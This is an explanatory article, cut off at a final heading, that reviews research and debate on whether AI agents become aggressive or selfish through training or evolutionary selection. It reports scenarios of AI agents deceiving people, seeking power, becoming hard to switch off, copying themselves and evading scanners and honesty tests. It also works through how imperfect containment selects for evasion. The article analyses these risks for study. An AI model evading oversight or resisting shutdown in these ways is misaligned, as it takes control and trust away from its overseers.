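# Do AI agents become aggressive or self-interested as they are trained?

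## What it means for an agent to become aggressive or self-interested

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal or score. Developers usually train an agent rather than write out its behaviour by hand. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, or picks among many variants of it, until it does well on whatever the developers measure. Because the procedure responds to results, the agent can develop unintended habits along with the intended skill. Researchers in AI, evolutionary biology and psychology disagree about whether aggression and self-interest are likely to be among those habits, and whether they would last.

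In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to play a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and apples grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam, which earned no points, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions leading to more points more likely. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if they had trained where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the other agent for a long time. Agents trained where apples were plentiful fired less.

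One shot cannot show whether the agents in the poor orchard became aggressive or just responded to their situation, because a disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of a policy, the whole rule that takes an agent from what it sees to what it does. They divided the number of shots an agent fired by the time that both players were in the game. A policy π with rate α(π) counts as cooperative when α(π) < α_c and as defecting when α(π) > α_d, where the experimenter picks the thresholds α_c and α_d. A policy between the thresholds gets no label.

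To separate an agent's tendencies from the effects of its situation, we have to move the agent, because a firing rate from a single orchard reflects both. Leibo and colleagues did this, though their aim was to work out what kind of game they had built. They took policies trained in poor and rich orchards, matched them against each other in the same game and recorded the scores. Most of the games that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the aggressive policy scores better whatever the other player does, but two peaceable players score better than two aggressive ones. These scores are possible only if the two kinds of policy kept behaving differently in identical surroundings. So training had given the agents tendencies that persisted when their surroundings changed, which is at least the beginning of a disposition.

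### Three senses of "selfish"

In biology, whether a behaviour is selfish depends on its effects on reproduction, regardless of intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists measure a behaviour's costs and benefits in expected offspring. By this measure, a vervet monkey is selfish if it stays silent when it sees a predator but benefits from other monkeys' alarm calls. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, applies this usage to AI and defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. A model could meet that definition without having any motives.

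The last few words of the definition matter because "selfish" has no meaning here unless the copying leaves someone else worse off. Any trait that evolves by natural selection must have increased the frequency of the genes behind it, so one can always tell a "selfish gene" story about it, even when the trait is altruism. (Richard Dawkins, who coined the phrase, fully admits it is a metaphor.) Using the word this loosely would also make a chatbot selfish merely because people copy it for being helpful.

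In everyday speech and most philosophy, selfishness is a matter of motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the debate between egoism and altruism as centrally about the psychology of human motivation. In this sense, an agent is selfish if it ultimately aims at its own good, though whether AI systems have aims at all is disputed. An agent can also help others without any motive to do so. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring and spends its life helping to raise the queen's. Biologists, who define altruism by its effects, consider the ant highly altruistic, though it presumably has no intentions.

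An agent can also behave selfishly as a means to some other goal, and this sense fits Gathering best. Shooting the rival was useful because it left more apples for the shooter. Nothing in the game rewarded an agent for another's loss, and nobody was copying the winners. The results support this reading. Agents that gave more weight to future points learned to fire more readily, as one would expect if the benefit of firing comes only later. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

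The remedy for selfish behaviour depends on which sense of "selfish" is meant. If an agent acts selfishly as a means to another goal, removing the advantage should stop the behaviour, at least if the agent keeps learning. This would do much less if the agent has a selfish motive. If "selfish" means that the behaviour helps the agent spread, the remedy is to change which variants get copied.

### Two kinds of aggression

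Psychologists usually include intent in the definition of aggression. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression*, for example, defines it as behaviour intended to cause another individual harm or pain. Intent is hard to establish in a machine, so this section defines aggression more loosely, as behaviour that harms or threatens another agent. Psychologists also distinguish reactive from proactive aggression, a distinction that applies easily to AI agents. Reactive aggression is a response to a threat or provocation, as when a child hits back after being teased. Proactive, or goal-directed, aggression is a way of getting something, as when a child uses force to dominate others.

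The anthropologist Richard Wrangham (2017) reports in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* that proactive (goal-directed) and reactive aggression differ in their triggers, neural pathways, development and function. Humans have a high propensity for proactive aggression compared with many primates, and a low propensity for reactive aggression. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) defines docility as a low propensity for reactive aggression, which is the trait experimenters selected for in tame silver foxes. Wrangham calls its relationship with proactive aggression, if there is one, unknown, so training AI agents to be docile may not make them less proactively aggressive. A language model that stays courteous when insulted has passed a test of reactive aggression only, which gives little information about whether it would harm someone who got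 in the way of its task.

*Maladaptive Aggression* describes the two kinds of aggression as partially overlapping and reports the criticism that a strict dichotomy is too simple for many real acts. Revenge, for example, can be both angry and carefully planned. The two kinds are also hard to separate in Gathering, where two aggressive policies typically took turns knocking each other out when they met. A count of shots does not distinguish the opening attack from the retaliation. To tell them apart, one would have to log what the rival had done just before each shot, and also pair the agent with a rival that never fires.

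### Two routes to such a trait

An agent might be aggressive or self-interested because selection favoured ancestors with that trait, or because the agent learned it.

Evolutionary training shapes agents through their ancestors, by copying the members of a population, varying the copies and selecting among them over generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. None of these requires genes, and *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) applies similar conditions to genetic algorithms, evolutionary robotics and self-reproducing computer code as well as to living things.

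This example uses the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for altruists and egoists. Programs meet in pairs and then copy themselves. Some are sharers and some are takers (variation), and every copy is of the same type as its parent (heredity). Two sharers make 11 copies each, and two takers make 5 each. When a taker meets a sharer, the taker makes 20 and the sharer none (differences in reproduction). If one program in ten is a taker and pairs form at random, a sharer can expect to make 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 copies, and a taker 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5. The takers' share rises from 10% to 17% in one generation, and then to 28%, 44% and 63%. As the takers spread, the average number of copies per program would fall from about 10.8 to 5, the level it would reach once no sharers were left.

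If everything else stays the same but programs meet only their own type, each sharer makes 11 copies and each taker makes 5, so the takers' share drops from 10% to just under 5% in a single generation. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they establish that selection is happening but not which type it favors.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not make AI selfish, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His opponents Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept this distinction. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they contrast breeder scenarios (domestication), in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios (feral evolution), in which selection arises in an open environment.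 According to *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an ordinary evolutionary algorithm is a form of artificial selection, because it selects centrally, in synchronised generations and with a constant population size. Programs that replicate themselves undergo natural selection, and their populations grow, shrink and occasionally die out.

Developmental training can use a single agent, without a population, that learns in stages within one lifetime, as a child does. The agent's traits come from what it starts with and what it experiences. The Gathering agents also learned within one lifetime, but not in planned stages.

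The two routes can be combined, with different results from selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour is fixed, and Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. Darwinian selection can only spread a behaviour that some individuals already have, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those individuals are rare at first. With learning, adaptation no longer depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. The paper is about useful adaptation, but the same reasoning should apply to unwelcome traits. A learner could become aggressive without having any aggressive ancestors, and its successors may then inherit that aggression.

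Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, mostly follow the developmental route, because a single model is trained in successive stages, which is more like schooling than breeding. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, which contains threats and swindles as well as kindness. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, and a reward function (a rule that scores its behaviour) determines which tendencies grow stronger.

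Selection plays a peripheral role. Developers compare several versions of a model, keep one and often build the next model from it, and users abandon some products for others. The AI Safety Book applies Lewontin's conditions to AI development as a whole and judges that the process probably meets them. Because a retained model passes on what it has learned, the succession is closer to Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case than to their Darwinian one. A few systems also run an explicit evolutionary loop. Lo and Zhao give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

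### A phase or a lasting trait

A phase is a period in which a disposition appears and after which it recedes. To find out whether an agent is going through one, researchers can save copies of it throughout training, known as checkpoints, and give every copy the same tests. A tendency that climbs and later falls would suggest a phase, and one that climbs and stays up would suggest a trait. (Under evolutionary training the thing to plot is the share of aggressive individuals in each generation.)

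Such a curve can be misleading, however, as Gathering shows. The agents at first chose all their actions at random, to explore, and the random share fell from 100% to 10% during training. Firing was one of eight available actions, so an untrained agent fired on about one step in eight even though it had no tendency to fight. Someone who only plotted shots over time might conclude that the agents started out aggressive. Conversely, a peaceful start may only mean that the agent cannot aim yet, since hitting a moving rival is harder than walking up to an apple, and larger neural networks learned to attack more readily than small ones.

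A decline in shooting late in training is also hard to interpret. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, and Leibo and colleagues attributed this to the agents getting better at avoiding the beam. So when two agents learn together, shooting may decline because the targets have learned to dodge, even if the shooter is no less aggressive. Tests that compare successive checkpoints should turn off the agents' random choices and use the same opponents each time.

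Researchers should also test the agent with scarce and plentiful resources, and with hostile and harmless partners. Aggression that appears in only one of these settings is probably a response to it. If it appears in most of them at one checkpoint and is gone from most of them later, that is good evidence of a phase. A trait should persist across settings and checkpoints, even after the conditions that produced it have ended. When aggression seems to have gone, researchers should also return the agent to the conditions that first produced it. If the agent relearns the behaviour far faster than it did the first time, later training probably hid the disposition without removing it.

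*Development of Aggression Subtypes from Childhood to Adolescence* sets out an argument from social learning theory that gives some reason to expect goal-directed aggression to remain stable or increase with age, because each success reinforces it. In Gathering, the differences in firing rate emerged early and mostly persisted, and where further learning changed the rate, it almost always raised it. These results are consistent with the argument, but the agents stayed in the conditions that had made shooting worthwhile, so either hypothesis would predict persistence.

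### The main views

The AI Safety Book argues that selection among AI systems will tend to produce selfish behaviour because it lacks the genetic relatedness that lets organisms evolve altruism. Boudry, in Quillette, denies that this follows, since humans can control which systems reproduce, as they do with domestic animals. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. Other writers argue, without appealing to evolution, that an agent that learns from reward will be callous unless its designers build in social drives, such as sympathy or the wish for approval. Some compare training to childhood and expect aggression or selfishness to appear while an agent is immature and to recede as training continues. Others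 hold that a language model has no general drift in either direction and takes its dispositions from the characters in its training text and from whatever its later training rewards.

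## The case that evolutionary selection makes AI agents selfish

Much of the debate about AI and evolution responds to Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between firms and between militaries weakens human control over which systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish variants. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish. Hendrycks presents this as a possibility, and he thinks that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it.

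Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, in the evolutionary sense, which implies no motive. He writes that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, an AI also counts as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this definition, selfish AIs probably exist already, and many of them are ordinary software products. Hendrycks also makes a narrower and more worrying claim, that agents will come to deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off. That claim needs separate support, since an agent could put someone out of work without doing any of those things.

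### Why selection would act on AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in reproduction). He expects many AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because an army and an advertising firm want different things from an agent. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy and adjust existing systems, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some agents will spread further than others, as some products do.

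He compares this with web browsers. Some websites required Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and users could not remove it, but it still lost ground to Google Chrome, which worked better with the modern web. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design had spread into a rival's product.

Browsers are a fair example of selection outside biology, but not an alarming one, because people chose the browser that served them better and the browsers changed to suit them. Hendrycks's argument requires selection to favour traits that people would reject if they could choose freely. Competition can cause this by putting people at a disadvantage when they make the choice everyone would prefer.

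Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents may behave the same most of the time, but the rival's has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect. The law-abiding company then has to loosen its instructions or lose business. Hendrycks expects a similar pressure in war. In his hypothetical example, leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back means certain defeat. They might reasonably accept that risk. But if ten countries each took such a risk independently, the chance that at least one lost control would be about 65%.

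As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks describes how developers have repeatedly given up some understanding of their AI systems in exchange for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, was given only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself, which made its decisions much harder to follow. Language models have since picked up abilities from their training text that their developers did not anticipate.

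This history supports the premise that competition weakens control. It is much weaker evidence about selfishness, because a system can be opaque without being selfish. AlphaZero, for example, is opaque but does nothing to stop people from deleting it.

### Why selection would favour selfish variants

Hendrycks takes his examples of selfishness from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made a lion care for all cubs equally would leave fewer copies of itself and disappear. Cuckoos use deception rather than violence, laying their eggs in other birds' nests and leaving the hosts to raise the chicks. Neither animal needs to intend any harm or know anything about genes. Even if selection does make AI agents selfish, it need not make them aggressive, because deception may spread better than fighting when it takes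 fewer resources.

He then describes how similar traits could spread among AI agents. A company might have one agent that is easy to switch off and another that has become entangled in its daily operations. When the company wants to cut costs, it is more likely to remove the first. After many such decisions in many companies, the remaining agents will be hard to remove, though nobody wanted this and no agent planned it.

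An agent can also spread by appearing more useful than it is. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge correct, so when those people are mistaken, developers reward answers that agree with the mistake. Power-seeking could also spread, because an agent with more money and influence is better at doing what its owner wants, which gives the owner a reason to keep it and other people a reason to adopt it.

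In all these cases a person still decides which agent to keep. The harmful trait spreads because it comes with something the person wants, such as convenience, reassurance or results. This makes the argument stronger in one way, since it doesn't assume that an AI has already gone rogue. But the outcome then depends on how well people can recognise harmful traits, and on whether they can give up the benefits that come with them. Hendrycks gives reasons to think people will often fail, but he does not measure how often. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, questions whether selection by people is the kind that produces selfishness.

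Hendrycks thinks selection would still tend to favor selfishness even if everyone would be better off in an unselfish population. He cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who pointed out that a population of altruists tends not to last, because selfish individuals exploit their generosity and leave more offspring. The takers in the earlier example spread among sharers in this way, even as the average number of copies fell. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could also end up worse off if selection locked them into endless conflict with each other.

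### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect humans

Evolution has produced plenty of altruism in nature. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks argues that we should not expect the same of AI, because altruism evolves only under certain conditions, and the relationship between humans and AI systems would not meet them.

One of these conditions is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if

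rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Roughly, r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helping gene than a random member of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Hendrycks gives the example of a gazelle that shrieks when it sees a lion. The shriek warns the herd but draws attention to the gazelle. Suppose shrieking reduces the gazelle's expected offspring by 0.3 and increases one listener's by 1. If the listener is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (rb) is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so the habit of shrieking can spread. If the listener is a cousin, rb is 0.125 and the habit dies out. With three cousins in earshot, the total is 0.375, so the habit can spread.

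(Hendrycks writes the condition the wrong way round. He says that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it has to be smaller. His conclusion survives the correction.)

A human does not carry an AI agent's helping trait, so their relatedness, r, is about zero. However large the human's benefit, b, the product rb is also about zero, so kin selection cannot favor helping humans in ways that reduce the agent's own reproduction. Between two exact copies of an agent, r is 1, so an agent would give up 0.9 copies of itself to let its twin make one more. Kin selection would therefore make AI agents generous to each other, and Hendrycks expects this to work against humans, as nepotism works against outsiders.

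This argument has a gap, because Hamilton's rule concerns help that reduces the helper's own reproduction. If people make more copies of an agent because it helps them, c is negative, and the condition holds even when r is zero. Biologists would not call such help altruism, but people would still benefit from it. The absence of kinship matters most where people no longer decide which agents get copied.

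The other mechanism is reciprocity, which can make helping worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects a favour in return. Suppose the helper gives up 1 unit, a returned favour provides 3, and there is a 50% chance of meeting again. The helper can expect to get back 1.5 units for each unit given up, so it gains by helping. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from third parties, who prefer to help those with a good reputation.

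Hendrycks thinks this would protect people only while they have something to offer. If the returned favour in the example drops from 3 units to 1, the helper expects to get back only 0.5, so it does better by keeping its unit. He compares our position to that of ravens. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do so little for us. Very capable AI agents could still benefit from cooperating with each other, but humans would be left out.

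The comparison with ravens is incomplete because AI systems depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories they need, whereas humans do not depend on ravens in this way. A weaker party can remain worth cooperating with as long as it controls something the stronger party cannot get elsewhere. So reciprocity could continue after AI agents become more capable than humans. It would fail once they could maintain and expand their own hardware without us, which may happen much later.

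Hendrycks also considers group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. This would favour kindness to humans only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, and he doubts that they would. Group selection can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but viciously attack other troops.

Some people hope that more intelligent agents will be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this requires that there are moral truths reason can discover, that these truths are good for humans, and that agents act on them once they know them. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be about one in three.

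### A simple model of selfish variants spreading

The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that Hendrycks's argument lacks a formal model. The model below is about the simplest possible. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data on AI systems.

Suppose that 1% of a large population of agents is selfish, and that a selfish agent leaves 10% more copies in each generation than an unselfish one. The easiest thing to track is the odds, which is the number of selfish agents divided by the number of unselfish ones. The odds start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after n generations they are

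1.1ⁿ / 99

The two types are equally common when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2. So the selfish agents become the majority after about 48 generations.

| Generation | Selfish share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

Selfish agents make up less than a tenth of the population for more than half of the time they take to become a majority, so someone who watched only their overall share might notice little until late. The starting share has a surprisingly small effect on that time. If one agent in a million were selfish at first, instead of one in a hundred, selfish agents would take about 145 generations to reach half the population, which is three times as long. The size of their advantage matters much more. Starting from one in a hundred, they need about 462 generations if their advantage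 is 1% instead of 10%, and only 7 if they leave twice as many copies as the others.

The model depends on the strong assumptions that every copy has the same type as its parent, that selfish agents keep their 10% advantage however common they become, and that the population is large enough to ignore luck. Selfish agents might do worse once they mostly meet each other. Luck also matters when they are rare. If a single new selfish agent in a stable population left 1.1 copies on average, with the usual random variation, its line would still die out by chance about 82% of the time.

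The most important assumption in the model is that nobody intervenes. Suppose developers find and delete a fraction d of the selfish agents in each generation. The odds of an agent being selfish are then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) per generation, which is less than 1 whenever d is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With a 10% advantage, selfish agents still take over if developers delete 5% of them per generation, but they slowly die out if developers delete 10%, because the factor is then 0.99. Retraining selfish agents to be unselfish has nearly the same effect as deleting them while they are rare.

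Hendrycks does appeal to some mathematics, namely the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the change in the trait from the agent to its copies. Bars mark averages. In the model, z is 1 for a selfish agent and 0 for an unselfish one. Suppose 1% of agents are selfish at first, and a selfish agent leaves 1.1 copies while an unselfish one leaves 1. The covariance in the first generation is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, and the average number of copies is 1.001. The selfish share therefore rises by about 0.1 percentage points, to 1.1%. The last term is zero because the copies are exact. If developers retrained some of the selfish copies to be unselfish, it would be negative.

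The Price equation holds whether a trait is increasing or decreasing. If people prefer to copy unselfish agents, the covariance between selfishness and number of copies is negative, and the equation describes selfishness decreasing. We can use the equation to describe natural selection among AI agents, but not to predict which agents selection will favour.

The worked model addresses only part of Cowen's complaint. It shows that a small, steady advantage is enough for a rare type to take over, but it assumes that selfish agents have such an advantage, which is the main point in dispute. A better model would derive the 10% from how people and companies behave, including how often owners keep an agent because it is hard to remove, how often they withdraw one after catching it misbehaving, and how quickly firms copy successful rivals. It would also need to relate the number of copies to influence,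 since Hendrycks's conclusion concerns the most influential agents, and one agent that runs a power grid may matter more than a million that write advertisements.

### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on evolvable AI

In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher made a related case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask when AI systems could begin to evolve in the full Darwinian sense, and how those systems would behave. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can all evolve.

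Some of the conditions for AI to evolve by selection already exist. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains in its account of the paper that people can copy models, the copies can differ in design and training data, and developers are more likely to reuse the variants that perform well. AI systems can also influence their own reproduction, which languages and most other evolving technologies cannot do. The biologists and their co-author expect agentic AI, which acts on its own over many steps, to bring AI evolution closer.

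Most current methods fit the paper's breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, rather than its ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Müller and his co-authors think that techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving towards an ecosystem scenario, because that machine's agents also improve the system that improves them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still set the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

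A breeder scenario can also become less safe over time, according to the paper. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape from them, so successful selection may weaken the developers' control.

This argument shows that AI systems may become more able to escape, which is different from becoming more inclined to. A very capable system with no tendency to escape could be quite safe. Systems would become more inclined to escape only if some further process rewarded escaping or something closely related to it.

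In a passage that Boudry quotes, the biologists and their co-author suggest that such a process might arise because selection continues after a system leaves its developer. Even if the developer selects for docility, online platforms may prefer systems that hold people's attention or get past filters, and attackers will prefer systems that are good at attacking. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the internal numbers it learned in training) are public, so these later users can also breed models for the traits they want. Humans are still making each of these choices, but nobody is choosing for the population of AI systems as a whole.

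In an ecosystem scenario, traits can spread without anyone wanting them. The evidence comes partly from biology and partly from simulated worlds such as Tierra, where self-copying programs evolved into parasites. The paper adds that an evolved system could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. The release also warns that AI systems and humans share resources, so an efficient self-copier would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. How soon would depend on how fast the system could spread and what stood in its way.

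No AI population is known to have evolved into such a state. In their later reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues do cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. It is also unclear where a breeder scenario would end and an ecosystem scenario begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds because they think the distinction will be hard to use in regulation without them.

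### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Hendrycks points out that the effect of selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. In the worked model, the selfish agents needed about 48 generations to become more than half the population. That would take 1,200 years for a species with a generation time of 25 years, 24 years if developers released a new generation of models every six months, and seven weeks if agents copied themselves every day. Hendrycks speculates that future AI systems could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

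AI systems could also adapt more in each generation than organisms do. Organisms depend on random mutations, most of which do not help. An AI system could work out which ability it lacks, then write the code for it or take the code from elsewhere. Open Forum compares taking code in this way to bacteria picking up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. A system could also pass what it had learned directly to its copies, as in the Lamarckian model that Lo and Zhao describe.

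All of this would make selection faster, but not more likely to favour selfishness. If people control which systems reproduce, they can use that speed to breed out a fault. The danger is greatest where nobody controls this, because a harmful variant might become common before anyone noticed it.

### Why imperfect containment selects for evasion

The paper's strongest argument is that once a population of AI systems is copying itself, any attempt to control it that is less than fully effective will favour the systems that can get around it. Antibiotics have a similar effect on bacteria, killing the susceptible ones and leaving the resistant ones to multiply. According to the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection would act most strongly on the traits that help systems escape control.

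An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1,000 unwanted programs are spreading across a network, and 10 of them have a trait that hides them from a scanner. Each scan deletes 90% of the programs it can detect. The first scan deletes 891 programs, which raises the hidden programs' share of the population from 1% to 9%. If the survivors copy themselves back up to 1,000 after every scan, and both kinds copy at the same rate, the hidden ones make up 50% after the second scan and 91% after the third. The fourth scan deletes only about 81 programs.

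If a weaker scanner deleted only half of the detectable programs in each sweep, the hidden ones would need seven sweeps to become the majority. A very good but imperfect scanner therefore spreads the ability to hide faster than a mediocre one, though a perfect scanner would leave nothing to select from.

Imperfect control can still be useful, just as antibiotics still cure many infections. In the example, some programs could already hide when the sweeps began. If none could at first, and the ability arose in one copy in 100,000, a population of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing a program that could hide, while a population of 10 million would contain about 100 of them. Early control can therefore work without being perfect, because keeping numbers low leaves fewer chances for such a program to arise. This advantage would shrink if AI systems could design a way to hide rather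 than acquire one only by chance.

The same problem can arise inside an AI company, even though no program there is copying itself. When developers test several versions of a model and discard the ones that behave badly, they keep both the versions that generally behave well and any that behave well only in the test. Hendrycks expects even a reliable lie detector to have this weakness. He cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that humans evolved to deceive themselves because people who believe their own falsehoods are harder to catch. An AI agent that sincerely but wrongly believed its plans were safe for people would pass an honesty test, and developers who relied on the test would keep the agent.

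## The case that human selection makes AI agents docile

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. In their paper in *Philosophical Studies*, they argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". When he shows that AI systems evolve, he means any process that meets the three conditions, including a farmer choosing which cows to breed. When he predicts selfish agents, he relies on what selection does in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference greatly affects what selection produces, even though it doesn't affect whether selection is taking place.

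### How Darwinian the evolution of AI is

Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using Darwinian spaces, a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Godfrey-Smith places populations along several dimensions rather than simply asking whether they evolve by natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations that rank high on all of them are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and the rest are more or less marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating. Empires are marginal because they don't have offspring in any clear sense, even though strong ones grow and weak ones disappear.

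Variation arises differently in AI systems than in the paradigm case of natural selection. Organisms vary partly through rare copying errors (in animals and plants, at most about one per ten billion base pairs of DNA in each generation). Developers change AI systems on purpose, with some idea of what each change will do, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They also borrow from their rivals, so a feature can spread from one lineage to another, whereas an animal inherits almost everything from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection has less effect on a population whose lineages mix in this way.

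These differences offer less protection than they seem to. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, yet they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Large, deliberate changes could introduce a harmful trait as easily as a harmless one. Boudry and Friederich themselves put most weight on whether selection is blind or guided by someone with a purpose. Even if all the variation were random, a breeder with a goal would determine which variants accumulated.

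Biologists usually consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems so far qualify fully, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release, and models like GPT-4 do not produce successors by competing in the wild.

Domestication does not guarantee gentleness, because human selection produces whatever traits the selectors want. Most dog breeders select for meekness, and people usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. But some breeders select fighting dogs for ferocity, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would be domesticating them in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich say that we should not equate "domesticated" with "safe". The case for docile AI therefore depends on whether the people selecting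 AI systems want docility.

### What buyers and regulators want

Boudry and Friederich think that human selection mostly does make AI agents docile. In a plain-language essay on their paper, Boudry points out that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, its developer hurries to retrain it. Some chatbots have become so cautious that customers find them boring. Rival governments also have reason to want obedience, since even a state that wants robots to kill its enemies has no use for robots that turn on their makers.

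Hendrycks would answer that competition forces developers to give up safety even if they don't want to. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much less dangerous, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition between operators would erode reactor safety.

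AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will struggle to list in advance everything that could go wrong. Boudry and Friederich answer that more uses also bring more tests and more selectors, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness. A second difference is that nobody fully understands how deep-learning systems work inside. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes, though they admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

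A third difference seems more important than these two. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported, whereas an AI agent may harm people other than its owner, and the owner may not notice or may even profit. In Hendrycks's example, the company that tells its agent not to get caught gets what it wants, while other people are harmed. Such a market selects for obedience to the owner, but an obedient agent can still be aggressive towards everyone else, as a guard dog can. Liability law and regulation, both of which Boudry and Friederich mention, can penalize the owner for this harm. But aviation then supports only the claim that competition makes a technology safer when the people it harms can penalize the seller.

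### What they concede about feral evolution

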